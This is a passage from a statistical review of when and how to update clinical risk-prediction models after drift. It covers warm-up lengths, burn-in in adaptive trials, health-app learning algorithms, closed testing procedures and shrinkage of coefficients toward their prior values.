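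Individual risk estimates needed more patients to stabilize. Their mean interval width fell to 0.1 at 1,500 patients, and the strictest rule for individual risks required 1,800. Adding a curved effect for one predictor raised the number of patients needed for a slope of 0.9 from 1,100 to 1,700. Sequential checks can also shorten the wait. Legha and colleagues' calculation would have given 2,931 patients if they had assumed a c-statistic of 0.60.

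Each additional check increases the probability that the warm-up will end too early by chance, as with interim analyses in a trial. Christodoulou and colleagues also found that bootstrap estimates of performance were too favourable in small samples, compared with performance on patients left out of the fitting. They advise fixing the modelling method and the stopping rule in advance, calculating a minimum sample size first, and requiring success on more than one check. They consider the method most suitable when outcomes are known immediately or after a short follow-up.

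Both studies developed new models and added patients in random order, which removes any drift. A hospital's patients arrive over time, and its learning curve could level off when the oldest data are already out of date. A stable refit may also be no better than the live model, so a hospital still has to compare the two on new patients.

### Retraining after a sudden change

Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, present CALIPER, a method for use after a drift detector has raised an alarm. It estimates how much data collected after the alarm a model needs for stable retraining, without retraining the model at each step. They designed it for streams of measurements, such as sensor readings, in which similar states tend to lead to similar next states.

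CALIPER predicts each new reading from the one before it, using a regression on pairs of consecutive readings collected since the alarm. It does this at seven settings, ranging from one that weights all past pairs equally to the most local, which puts nearly all the weight on the pairs most similar to the current reading. CALIPER signals that retraining can begin if the total prediction error never rises as the regression becomes more local. It also requires enough similar readings, with an effective sample size at the most local setting of at least three times the number of variables plus one.

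Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining after a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings on four non-clinical datasets: human motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic equations. With one of their two drift detectors, they report average squared error for 16 combinations of dataset and model type. CALIPER had a lower error than the 128-reading rule in 14 combinations, than the 512-reading rule in 11 and than the 2,048-reading rule in 13. It beat all three in 8 combinations, and in the other 8 its error was up to 16% above that of the best fixed size. The abstract's claim that CALIPER "consistently matches or exceeds the best fixed data size" is therefore too strong.

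The experiment does show that a fixed size that works well on one problem can work badly on another. For a simple neural network, 512 readings was the best fixed size on the chemical plant data and the worst on motion capture, where the error was more than twice that of the 128-reading rule. CALIPER is unlikely to work on ordinary admissions data, because one patient's blood tests do not predict the next patient's. It might suit continuous bedside monitoring, but that would need its own study.

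### What waiting costs

Throughout the warm-up, doctors continue to use a model that may be out of date. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) predicted 28-day survival for patients at 12 New York hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Survival was 77% among the patients used to develop and first test the model and 89% among the 25,677 who came later. Without updates, the model's predictions for the later group were off by about 12 percentage points on average. Levy and colleagues also checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check every 500 patients, and recalibrated whenever the average error passed 3 points. This cut the overall error to 1.6 points, or 2.1 when they changed only the intercept. The comparison shows how large the error can become if a model is never updated,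 but does not show when the first update should come.

The transplant registry from the previous section allows a rough estimate. Suppose mortality falls suddenly and then stays at its new level, so that the old model adds 0.0072 to the log loss for each patient. The registry makes one update, after m patients, and uses the result for everyone else who arrives over six years, about 10,944 patients in all. For an update with k parameters, the total extra loss is

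0.0072m + (10,944 − m) × k/(2m)

Waiting increases the left-hand term, the cost of the old model, and reduces the right-hand term, the cost of noise.

| Warm-up | Patients | Total extra loss, new intercept | Total extra loss, full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 456 | 15 | 176 |
| 2 quarters | 912 | 12 | 89 |
| 4 quarters | 1,824 | 16 | 51 |
| 8 quarters | 3,648 | 27 | 41 |
| Never update | – | 79 | 79 |

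The best single time to update is after about 870 patients for a new intercept and about 3,400 for a full refit. Updating the intercept at any point from one to four quarters gives a similar result. A full refit before the break-even point of 1,050 patients is worse than no update.

These figures assume that each outcome reaches the registry immediately. With the real delay of a year, the old model would stay in use for another 1,824 patients, and the lowest total for a new intercept would double to about 24. The example also assumes that only the intercept has drifted, which puts the refit at a disadvantage.

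The registry can use different warm-ups for different kinds of update. If it changed the intercept after two quarters and refitted the whole model after eight, the total extra loss would be about 23, compared with 41 if it kept the old model until the refit.

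## What trials and treatment apps show about waiting before adapting

Statisticians have compared warm-up lengths for clinical trials that adapt while they run. In these trials, early results affect which treatment later patients get, so a chance result also affects the data the trial collects next. Some health apps similarly use earlier responses to decide when to send a prompt.

### How a lucky streak shifts a trial

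Response-adaptive randomisation changes patients' chances of getting each treatment as results come in. The aim is to give more patients the better treatment before the trial ends. A common Bayesian version has four steps:

1. Treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for both treatments, A and B.
2. After each outcome, calculate the probability that A has the higher success rate.
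3. Give the next patient A with that probability, and B otherwise.
4. Continue to the planned number of patients, then test whether the treatments differ.

Suppose treatments A and B each cure half of the patients who receive them. Two patients get each treatment, and only the two on A recover. The calculated probability that A is better is now 95%, so the next patient has a 95% chance of getting A. One trial in eight would start with a streak like this for one of the treatments. If the fifth patient gets A and does not recover, the sixth still has an 89% chance of getting A. B's record stays at zero out of two until another patient gets B, and a 95-to-5 split gives B to only about one patient in 20.

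A burn-in assigns equal numbers of patients to each treatment before the split can change, but it does not make lopsided splits much rarer. With ten patients on each treatment, chance alone still produces a split of at least 95 to 5 in about 12% of trials, because a gap of 40 percentage points in success rates is now enough to cause it. The burn-in does guarantee at least ten patients on each treatment in the final comparison.

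### False positives with and without a burn-in

Tang, Baas and colleagues (2026), in *A burn-in(g) question*, calculated the effect of burn-in length for two-treatment trials of up to 240 patients. For every possible burn-in length, they worked out the exact probability of every possible combination of successes and patients on each treatment, rather than simulating trials.

Tang and colleagues mainly measured the type I error rate, the probability of finding a difference between two equally good treatments. Trialists usually aim for 5%. The researchers used a common test that finds a difference if, at the end of the trial, the probability that one treatment is better passes a threshold. They set the threshold to give a 5% error rate when both treatments succeed half the time. The table uses figures from their preprint, *A burn-in(g) question* (2025), to show the highest error rate across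 all other success rates.

| Share of all patients in the burn-in | Highest error rate, 60 patients | Highest error rate, 240 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 100% (no adaptation) | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Without a burn-in, the error rate is highest when both treatments nearly always work. Whichever treatment is ahead then keeps succeeding, so the split of patients stays lopsided. When both treatments usually fail, each failure shifts the split back towards the other treatment.

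A burn-in of half the trial removes most of the excess error. Some remains because the other half of the patients still get treatments based on results that differ only by chance when the two treatments are equal. The threshold is also right for only one success rate. This is a problem even when the trial never adapts, which is why the error rate for 240 patients is 5.7% in the last row.

Tang and colleagues recommend exact tests for trials that must keep the error rate below 5%. These tests account for the adaptive allocation and stay within the limit at any success rate and with any burn-in. Trial designers can then choose the burn-in for its effect on power (the probability of detecting a real difference) and on patients.

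With one of the exact tests and 240 patients, average power was highest with a burn-in of about 100 patients per treatment. This was slightly better than equal allocation throughout, so a longer burn-in does not always increase power. A short burn-in can also put more patients on the better treatment than no burn-in. In a 60-patient trial with a true difference of 10 percentage points, the average share of patients who got the better treatment was highest with a burn-in of one patient per treatment.

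Early noise can also lead a trial to assign most patients to the worse treatment. With 60 patients and success rates of 40% and 50%, Tang and colleagues report a 22% probability that at least 33 patients get the worse one. The expected harm is small, starting at 0.3 extra failures compared with equal allocation, because the success rates are close. With 240 patients and a difference of at least 20 percentage points, the probability of such an imbalance is below 1% regardless of the burn-in length.

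### Twenty to thirty patients, or a quarter of the trial

An older rule of thumb is a burn-in of at least 20 to 30 patients per treatment. Thorlund, Haggstrom and colleagues (2018) explain in *Key design considerations for adaptive clinical trials* that the minimum exists because small datasets are more prone to random error. Tang and colleagues instead suggest about a quarter of the trial's patients per treatment, or half of the patients in total, when strict control of false positives is not essential.

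The two rules can differ widely. A burn-in of 20 to 30 patients per treatment takes up at least two-thirds of a 60-patient trial, and the highest error rate is below 6%. In a 240-patient trial, it takes up a quarter or less, and the highest error rate is roughly 8%. A fixed burn-in also leaves more bias in a larger trial, because the estimated difference between treatments tends to be too large and the average excess grows with the number of patients treated after the burn-in.

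Trial reports rarely explain their choice of burn-in. The preprint lists seven trials with burn-ins, including one that used 80 of its 250 patients and another that used 300 of 795. Only one of the seven gives a reason, which was to let at least one patient in each biomarker group finish treatment before adaptation began.

*Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula that sets a longer burn-in when the expected difference is hard to detect, and when the allocation rule reacts quickly or often ends far from its target. In a simulated 86-patient trial, the formula set a burn-in of 20 patients per treatment for the four-step method above. Using 20 patients per treatment instead of two cut the error rate of the Wald test, a standard test, from 21% to 14%, still well above the 6% under equal allocation. The score test, another standard test, had an error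 rate of 2.7% with the same burn-in, but its power was 66%, compared with 80% under equal allocation.

Pin and colleagues' further conclusion that their formula beats a fixed burn-in of a third of the patients per treatment is doubtful. In one of their comparisons, shortening the burn-in from 124 to 120 patients per treatment raises the Wald test's power from 71% to 80% and lowers the score test's from 82% to 68%. Four fewer patients per treatment could hardly change power that much, and the results for the two tests may have been swapped.

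### The ARREST trial redesigned

The ARREST trial compared ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, with standard life support. Its patients' hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not responded to standard treatment. The plan allowed up to 150 patients in groups of 30. The first group was split equally between the two treatments, and later groups could have between 25% and 75% of patients on either one. The trial stopped after the first group because the probability that ECMO was better had reached 0.9861, just above the early-stopping threshold of 0.986.

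The designers had chosen the threshold of 0.986 to give a 5% error rate if 12% of patients survived on both treatments. Tang and colleagues recalculated the error rate for survival rates from 2% to 22%, with burn-ins of 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 patients per treatment. They recalculated the threshold for each longer burn-in, still assuming 12% survival. The error rate exceeded 5% at some survival rate in that range for every burn-in except 75 per treatment, which leaves no patients to adapt for. An exact threshold kept the error rate below 5% with all five burn-ins.

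Longer burn-ins raised power but reduced the share of patients who got the better treatment. If false positives must stay below 5%, Tang and colleagues favour the exact threshold with a burn-in of 30 patients per treatment. For survival rates of 12% and 37%, this design has similar power to the original, about 90%, but gives somewhat fewer patients the better treatment. Keeping the burn-in at 15 per treatment with the exact threshold would benefit more patients, but power would fall below 80% for some of the survival rates they considered.

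The error rate of ARREST's design depended on a guess about survival, and a longer burn-in was a weaker remedy than a better threshold. This does not show that the trial reached the wrong answer.

### Learning algorithms in health apps

Apps make many small decisions about each user, so they can adapt much faster than trials. App designers set how often the algorithm makes decisions separately from how often it updates. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that makes five decisions a day but updates only at night.

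Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an algorithm sets the probability of sending a prompt, based on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the user opened the app the day before. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use by 79 people for 70 days each. The algorithm started from prior values based on a pilot study, with wide uncertainty around each value. These priors assumed that prompts had no effect on average, except for users who had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its estimates using all the data collected so far.

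The algorithm used one model for everyone. Each person contributed only 140 decisions and brushing varied a lot, so Trella and colleagues expected pooling the data to reduce noise enough to outweigh the loss of personalisation. They checked this afterwards by simulating the trial 500 times, using models fitted to data from 72 of the participants. Average brushing per session was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person, a small difference but too consistent to be chance.

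The researchers also tested whether the algorithm had found real effects. For mornings when a user had been brushing poorly, had received prompts about 45% of the time and had not opened the app the day before, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose during the trial. They then simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in that situation. The estimates rose in much the same way, so the rise in the actual trial was probably due to chance. In some other situations, the same check suggested that the algorithm had found a real effect.

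LowSalt4Life 2, an app for people with high blood pressure, updates its algorithm far less often. When a user arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, the app can send a notification. For the first two months, it does so with 80% probability. For some users, an algorithm then adjusts that probability to the situation, with updates two and four months after they join. In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) expected only two to four visits per person a week, each with a yes-or-no outcome (whether the user opened the app within 30 minutes). They wanted enough data between updates for each one to make a difference, and they thought habits could change within two months. Monthly updates would also have needed too much computing. At the expected rate, a person makes 17 to 35 visits in two months, and only about three to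 seven of those have no notification for comparison.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a shorter warm-up. In the first week, the app makes each activity suggestion with a probability of 50%, which gives as much data on what happens without a suggestion as with one. The first update comes on Monday night of the second week, and updates are weekly after that.

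*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) directly compares update intervals in simulations for an app. Updating everything weekly did worse than updating everything daily. Updating the main estimates daily and the model's higher-level settings weekly did about as well as updating everything daily, and the designers chose this mixed schedule. The daily changes can still be small, because each update also uses the prior and all earlier data.

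### What carries over to a risk model

The recommended burn-in of half a trial does not apply to a hospital's risk model, which has neither the fixed number of patients nor the final test of two treatments that the recommendation depends on. Tang and colleagues also assume that success rates stay constant, and they warn that burn-in data will not represent later patients if there is a strong time trend. Such trends are normal for a risk model, since drift is the reason to update it.

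Early errors are also easier to correct in a risk model that only predicts. When a trial shifts patients away from a treatment, it collects little further data that could correct an early mistake about that treatment. A hospital observes every patient's outcome, whatever risk the model predicted, so if an update makes predictions too high, comparing them with the next patients' outcomes will reveal the error. The high error rates of trials without a burn-in are therefore a poor guide to the danger of updating a risk model early.

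That advantage shrinks if doctors act on the predictions and so change the outcomes. Random allocation prevents this problem during a trial's burn-in by keeping earlier results from influencing treatment. A hospital's warm-up does not prevent it, because the old model stays in use and its predictions still affect treatment and therefore the data.

The principle behind Pin and colleagues' formula still applies to model updating. A more reactive procedure needs more data before it starts, so a full refit needs a longer wait than a new intercept. Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, add that small trials may do better with a fixed design or with prior information from outside the trial. A small hospital can similarly keep its model locked or hold new estimates close to their prior values.

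The Oralytics check for chance learning would also work for a risk model. An analyst can simulate outcomes for recent patients from the current model's predictions, so that the data contain no drift, and then run the planned update on the simulated data. Repeating this several hundred times shows how far the coefficients move through chance alone. If the real update moves them no further, the hospital has little evidence that the update is correcting drift.

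## Letting the data decide how many coefficients to change

When a warm-up ends, the hospital must choose whether to keep, recalibrate or refit the model. An update chosen in advance can easily be too small or too large for the drift that has occurred. The hospital also can't just pick the update that fits the new data best, because that is always the full refit. Selection procedures therefore allow a larger change only when the data give clear evidence that a smaller one is not enough.

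### The closed testing procedure

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction*, proposed such a procedure for logistic regression. It requires the original model's coefficients and the new patients' data, but not the data used to develop the model. It consists of up to three likelihood ratio tests, each comparing the full refit with something simpler. The test statistic is

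X² = 2n × (log loss of the simpler model − log loss of the full refit)

with both log losses measured on the n patients in the update data. The test asks whether the gap is larger than noise would produce. If the simpler model is right, X² follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters in the refit, and its average equals that number.

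The analyst first chooses a significance level, usually 5%, and then works down this table. The model has p coefficients plus an intercept.

| Compare the full refit with | Degrees of freedom | 5% threshold for X² when p = 7 | If X² is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | p + 1 | 15.5 | Keep the original model and stop |
| The model with a new intercept | p | 14.1 | Change only the intercept and stop |
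| The model with a new intercept and slope | p − 1 | 12.6 | Change the intercept and slope |

Whenever X² exceeds the threshold, the analyst moves to the next row. If X² exceeds it in all three rows, the hospital adopts the full refit.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to outcomes with more than two categories. Each extra category needs its own set of coefficients, so with seven predictors and three categories the first test has 16 degrees of freedom instead of 8.

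### Why the order limits false alarms

If the original model is still exactly right, the procedure changes it only when the first test gives a false alarm, which has a 5% probability. The later tests can make the change larger but cannot start one. If the analyst instead tested each of the three updates against the original model and acted on any significant result, the probability of an unnecessary change would be about 11% for a model with seven coefficients.

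In large samples, the probability of changing more than necessary is at most 5%, whatever has drifted. If only the intercept has drifted, the model with a new intercept is right, and the second test has a 5% probability of rejecting it. If all the coefficients have also shrunk by the same proportion, the third test limits the probability of an unnecessary refit to 5%.

The second and third tests also make the comparison fairer. When the outcome rate has changed, a full refit fits far better than the original model simply because it includes a new intercept. An analyst who ran only the first test would credit the whole improvement to the new predictor coefficients.

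### A prostate cancer model that needed only a new intercept

In their first clinical example, Vergouwe and colleagues updated a model that used seven predictors to estimate the probability that a prostate cancer was indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. The model's developers had used data from 409 patients at two hospitals in the United States and Germany, of whom 20% had indolent cancer. The update used data from 278 men whose cancer had been found by screening in Rotterdam, of whom 136 (49%) had indolent cancer.

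The original model's predictions were far too low for the screened men. The calibration intercept was 2.58, so correcting for it raises a predicted probability of 10% to 59%. The calibration slope was 1.01, very close to the ideal value of 1.

Comparing the full refit with the original model gave an X² of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom, overwhelming evidence that the model needed some change. Comparing the full refit with the original model after updating only its intercept gave 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom (p = 0.40), close to the average of 7 expected from noise alone. The procedure therefore stopped there and changed only the intercept.

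The refit would have changed some coefficients a lot. The coefficient for one of the two biopsy grades went from −0.05 to −1.74, and the other changed sign, from −0.30 to 0.37. After a bootstrap correction for optimism, the refit had a calibration slope of 0.86 and the same c-statistic as the original model, 0.75. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the model to only the first 100 men, the corrected slope was 0.76.

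They also repeated the selection on random subsets of the men, starting at five events per coefficient and adding patients until they had used everyone. In 1,000 repetitions, the procedure chose a new intercept at nearly every sample size.

### Two examples that led to a refit

The second example model used three predictors, with eight coefficients, to predict death within six months of a head injury. The third predicted serious bacterial infection in children who came to a Rotterdam emergency department with a fever.

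| | Prostate cancer | Head injury | Childhood fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the update data | 278 | 822 | 2,019 |
| Events | 136 | 281 | 223 |
| Coefficients | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| X², refit against original model | 326 | 27 | 36 |
| X², refit against new intercept | 7.3 | 27 | 34 |
| X², refit against new intercept and slope | Not needed | 18 | 33 |
| Update selected | New intercept | Full refit | Full refit |

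The drop in X² from one row to the next shows how much each simpler update improved the fit. For head injury, a new intercept didn't help because the predictors already accounted for the higher death rate among the new patients (34%, compared with 24% of the original ones). Multiplying all the coefficients by 1.25 helped, but individual coefficients still fitted poorly. In the fever model, recalibration barely helped because the calibration intercept (−0.18) and slope (0.96) were already close to ideal. Refitting raised the coefficient for a fast heart rate from −0.05 to 0.48 and lowered the one for looking ill from 0.32 to 0.07.

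The amount of data mattered in both examples. For head injury, the first test became significant only after about 620 patients. In most small subsets, the procedure kept the original model or recalibrated it. Refitting on the first 200 patients would have given a corrected calibration slope of 0.82, compared with 0.96 on all 822. Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues (2019) updated EuroSCORE II in a Dutch national cohort and also concluded that more data allow a more extensive update (*Methods for updating a risk prediction model for cardiac surgery*). But the amount of data alone did not decide the result, since the prostate and fever examples both had about 19 events per coefficient and led to opposite choices.

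Neither refit improved predictions much. Each raised the c-statistic by 0.01 after correction for optimism, from 0.84 to 0.85 for head injury and from 0.76 to 0.77 for childhood fever.

The evidence of drift is also weaker than the tests suggest, because they treat the original coefficients as exact. The original fever model came from 1,750 children with 222 infections, about as many as in the update data. If the two samples are the same size and nothing has drifted, error in both sets of coefficients roughly doubles the average X², and the third test would favour a refit more than half the time. Allowing for this error raises the p-value of the third test from 0.001 to about 0.1 for childhood fever, and from 0.013 to about 0.1 for head injury. Vergouwe and colleagues suggest combining the development and update data if the development data are available and the two populations differ little,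 which keeps the information from the earlier patients.

### False alarms in small samples

The 5% limit is a large-sample result, so Vergouwe and colleagues checked it by simulation. They drew patients from each of the three datasets and generated outcomes from a known model, so that no update was needed. Each entry in the table is based on 2,000 samples and shows how often the procedure changed the model anyway.

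| Events per coefficient | Prostate cancer | Head injury | Childhood fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| 15 | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The excess is small even at five events per coefficient, which meant only 70 patients in the prostate example. Closed testing also gave much more accurate coefficients than refitting every time, with an average squared error of 1.0 compared with 8.0 for a full refit in the prostate model at five events per coefficient. However, this comparison favours closed testing because the simulated populations had not drifted, so a locked model would have had no coefficient error.

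### Comparing updates by resampling

Closed testing depends on counting parameters, so it does not suit a random forest or a neural network. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) introduces a procedure that needs only each update's predictions. The analyst draws repeated bootstrap samples from the update data, applies every candidate update to each sample, and measures the error on patients left out of that sample, so a refit gains no automatic advantage from fitting noise.

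The analyst then chooses the simplest update whose error is not significantly worse than that of the most accurate one. Feng illustrates the rule with an invented example that compares each update with a completely new model. Updating only the intercept is significantly worse than using the new model (p = 0.001), but updating both the intercept and slope is not (p = 0.06), so the hospital recalibrates. Feng also describes a rougher rule of choosing the simplest update whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

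Davis and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated populations with different kinds of drift. The choices mostly matched what had changed:

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or a modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | New intercept |
| Relation between predictors and outcome | Full refit |

The recommended updates were calibrated at least as well as more complex ones. Davis and colleagues then applied the procedure to two models for patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. For these models, small update samples led to simpler updates than later performance suggested were best.

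In a related conference abstract, Davis, Greevy and colleagues compared two kinds of logistic regression with a random forest and a neural network. The procedure mostly selected occasional recalibration, which gave better calibration than never updating or refitting every year. The four types of model needed different updates at different times, so one schedule may not work for all of a hospital's models.

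Davis and colleagues later combined the procedure with continuous monitoring of a model for kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation (*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*). This led them to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice over six years. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated risk.

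### Missed drift

Both procedures keep the simpler model when the evidence is unclear, so with few patients they often leave a drifted model unchanged. Closed testing is especially prone to this when only the intercept has changed, because its first test checks for changes in all the parameters at once.

For the transplant model, which has 15 parameters, the first closed test would detect the fall in mortality only about 29% of the time with one quarter's data, 59% with two quarters' and 94% with four. A test of the intercept alone would detect it 72% of the time with one quarter's data. But re-estimating the intercept from a single quarter's data would almost always improve predictions, so waiting for a significant result would usually do more harm than good.

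A hospital can avoid much of this by re-estimating at least the intercept once its warm-up is over, and using the second and third tests to decide whether to change anything else. This gives up the 5% limit on unnecessary intercept changes, but those changes do little harm when the sample is reasonably large.

### Refits released by chance

The false alarms that remain tend to cause large changes to the model. The three tests share most of their data and degrees of freedom, so a sample that gives a significant result on the first test by chance often does so on the others too. For a model with seven coefficients and no drift, roughly 60% of false alarms would end in a full refit.

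A refit adopted because of a false alarm also adds at least about twice as much error as an average refit. If the original model is right, a refit's extra log loss on new patients is about X²/(2n). X² averages 8 for this model, but a false alarm requires X² above 15.5.

Even a correct rejection of the simpler model does not show that the refit will predict better, because a slightly wrong model can still predict better than a noisy one. As a rough guide, a refit improves predictions only if X² is more than twice the degrees of freedom, the same threshold that Akaike's information criterion uses. With 7 degrees of freedom, this threshold is 14, almost the same as the 5% critical value of 14.1. With 15, it is 30, while the 5% critical value is only 25. A 5% significance level is therefore too lenient for larger models, and with 15 parameters a level of about 1% would be closer to this threshold.

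Vergouwe and colleagues accept that a selected refit may still be overfitted and recommend shrinking its coefficients afterwards. They left shrinkage out of the tests because it makes the degrees of freedom hard to determine.

An analyst can also check whether the choice depends on a few patients by repeating closed testing in many bootstrap samples and counting how often it selects each update. Bootstrapping tends to make the test select larger updates, because each sample keeps the chance patterns of the original data and adds its own. If the test still selects a small update in most samples, the hospital has good reason to reject a refit.

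### Repeated use

The 5% limit applies to a single use of the procedure. A hospital that tests a model on fresh data every quarter for six years uses it 24 times. If the model never drifts, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 71%. A false alarm also makes later changes more likely, because the noisy model it introduces is wrong, and the next quarter's tests may replace that model with another noisy refit. When Schnellinger and colleagues applied closed testing to the transplant model every quarter, the procedure selected a full refit 5 times out of 24, each based on about 60 deaths.

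Dividing the 5% equally among the 24 tests would restore the overall limit, but each test would need much stronger evidence. With one quarter of data, the first test would detect the fall in transplant mortality only about one time in 20. Feng lists how to handle repeated tests as an open research question for continually updated models.

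## Shrinking new coefficients toward their prior values

Under closed testing, the hospital either adopts a full refit or rejects it. Shrinkage lets the hospital move each coefficient part of the way from its prior value to its refitted value, and further when the data support the change more strongly.

### A heart attack model updated on 200 to 10,000 patients

*Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues, 2004) examines how the best way to update a model depends on sample size. The original model, developed on 3,339 patients from the TIMI-II trial, predicts death after a heart attack from eight yes/no predictors, such as shock, diabetes and age over 65. The new data came from GUSTO-I, a later trial with 40,830 patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. The model's predictions were too high for these patients. Among the tenth with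 the highest predicted risks, the average prediction was 35%, but 27% died.

The researchers drew update samples ranging from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths. They applied a range of updates to each sample and tested the results on other patients. Steyerberg, in *Clinical Prediction Models* (2009), lists eight options, from leaving the model alone to refitting it with eight extra predictors, and describes the results:

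- With small samples, it was best to change only the intercept, or the intercept and slope.
- With large samples, re-estimating individual coefficients improved ranking modestly, provided that the researchers shrank the new estimates.
- More extensive updates did better when the original model came from only 500 patients and the update sample was relatively large.

In a small sample, extra parameters can improve a model's fit without improving its expected predictions. In one subset of 429 patients, the recalibrated model had a c-statistic of 0.776, or 0.772 after a bootstrap correction for optimism. The refit with eight extra predictors, which had 15 additional parameters, scored 0.852 before correction but only 0.770 after it.

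*Improving prediction models with new markers* reports that re-estimating all the coefficients when adding a new test result to a model led to overfitting, and that shrinking them afterwards reduced it.

### The heuristic shrinkage rule

Steyerberg and colleagues shrank each refitted coefficient toward its recalibrated value, which is the old coefficient multiplied by the new common slope:

new = recalibrated + s × (refitted − recalibrated)

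s = (X² − df) / X²

Here X² and its degrees of freedom, df, come from the third closed test, which compares the refit with the recalibrated model. The rule subtracts df, the average X² that noise alone would produce, and treats the rest as real. If X² is below df, s is negative, and the analyst can set it to 0 and keep the recalibrated model. After shrinking the coefficients, the analyst re-estimates the intercept so that predicted and observed deaths agree.

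For the head injury model in the previous section, X² was 18 on 7 degrees of freedom, so s is (18 − 7)/18, or about 0.61. If the coefficient for age is 0.35 after recalibration and 0.42 after a refit, the shrunken coefficient is 0.35 + 0.61 × 0.07, or about 0.39.

The rule makes more difference when the two estimates are far apart. Steyerberg applies it to 2,188 GUSTO-I patients from the western United States. In this sample, X² was 24 on 7 degrees of freedom and s was 0.71. The last column of the table gives the much more precise coefficients from all 40,830 patients.

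| Predictor | Recalibrated | Refitted | Shrunken | Refitted on the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2.02 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Age over 65 | 1.12 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| High-risk heart attack | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Fast heart rate | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Chest pain for over an hour | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
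| Female sex | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

In the refit on the western patients, the coefficient for diabetes was only 0.07, suggesting that diabetes hardly mattered. Shrinkage raised it to 0.29, almost exactly the value in the whole trial. Of the eight coefficients, five moved closer to the whole-trial value, two moved away and one barely changed. This comparison is only a rough check, because some predictors may really have different effects in the western region.

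Shrinkage for new models usually pulls coefficients toward zero. Here that would have multiplied them all by 0.96 and left diabetes at 0.07.

### Why part of the way is better

The log loss calculation used earlier for break-even points also shows what a partial move gains. Count error in units of 1/(2n), so that estimating one parameter costs 1. In the head injury example, the refit estimates seven more parameters than the recalibrated model, which costs 7. The recalibrated model avoids that cost but leaves real differences uncorrected, at an estimated cost of 18 − 7 = 11. Moving a fraction s of the way costs

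7s² + 11(1 − s)²

This is lowest, at about 4.3, when s is 11/18, the value the heuristic rule gives. The true gain will be somewhat smaller because the analyst must estimate s from the same noisy data.

Shrinkage also limits the harm from refitting when no coefficient needs to change. With 7 degrees of freedom, the average loss from an unnecessary refit is 7, and shrinkage reduces it to about 0.6. In more than half of such samples, X² is below 7, so the rule keeps the recalibrated model.

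Error in the original coefficients is less of a problem for shrinkage than for closed testing, where it can look like drift. A wrong prior value should get less weight whether the error came from drift or from a small development sample, and X² tends to be larger in both cases.

### A prior is a penalty on change

Bayesian updating gives each coefficient a prior distribution, which describes how likely different values are before the new data arrive. A common choice is a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on the old coefficient, with standard deviation τ. Combining it with the new data gives a posterior distribution, and the most probable coefficients are those that minimise

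n × log loss + Σ (new coefficient − old coefficient)² / (2τ²)

The second term is a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of each coefficient's distance from its old value. Ordinary ridge regression penalises distance from zero instead. A small τ makes the penalty large, which keeps the new coefficients close to their old values.

An analyst can shrink new coefficients toward their prior values in standard software by entering the old linear predictor as an offset, fitting a correction to each coefficient and applying a ridge penalty to the corrections. A variant in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* uses the recalibrated model as the offset, so the penalty pulls the new coefficients toward the recalibrated ones.

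A prior also prevents the infinite coefficients that a refit can produce. For example, nine transplant patients had a rare complication and all survived. If the old model gave each of them a 13% risk of death, and the prior for the complication's coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.5, their survival would lower the coefficient by only about 0.24 and the predicted risk to 10.5%.

### A gradual warm-up

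Because the log loss term grows with the number of patients and the penalty does not, the prior matters less as data accumulate. For an intercept, Steyerberg gives the formula

new = old + w × (estimate from new data − old)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

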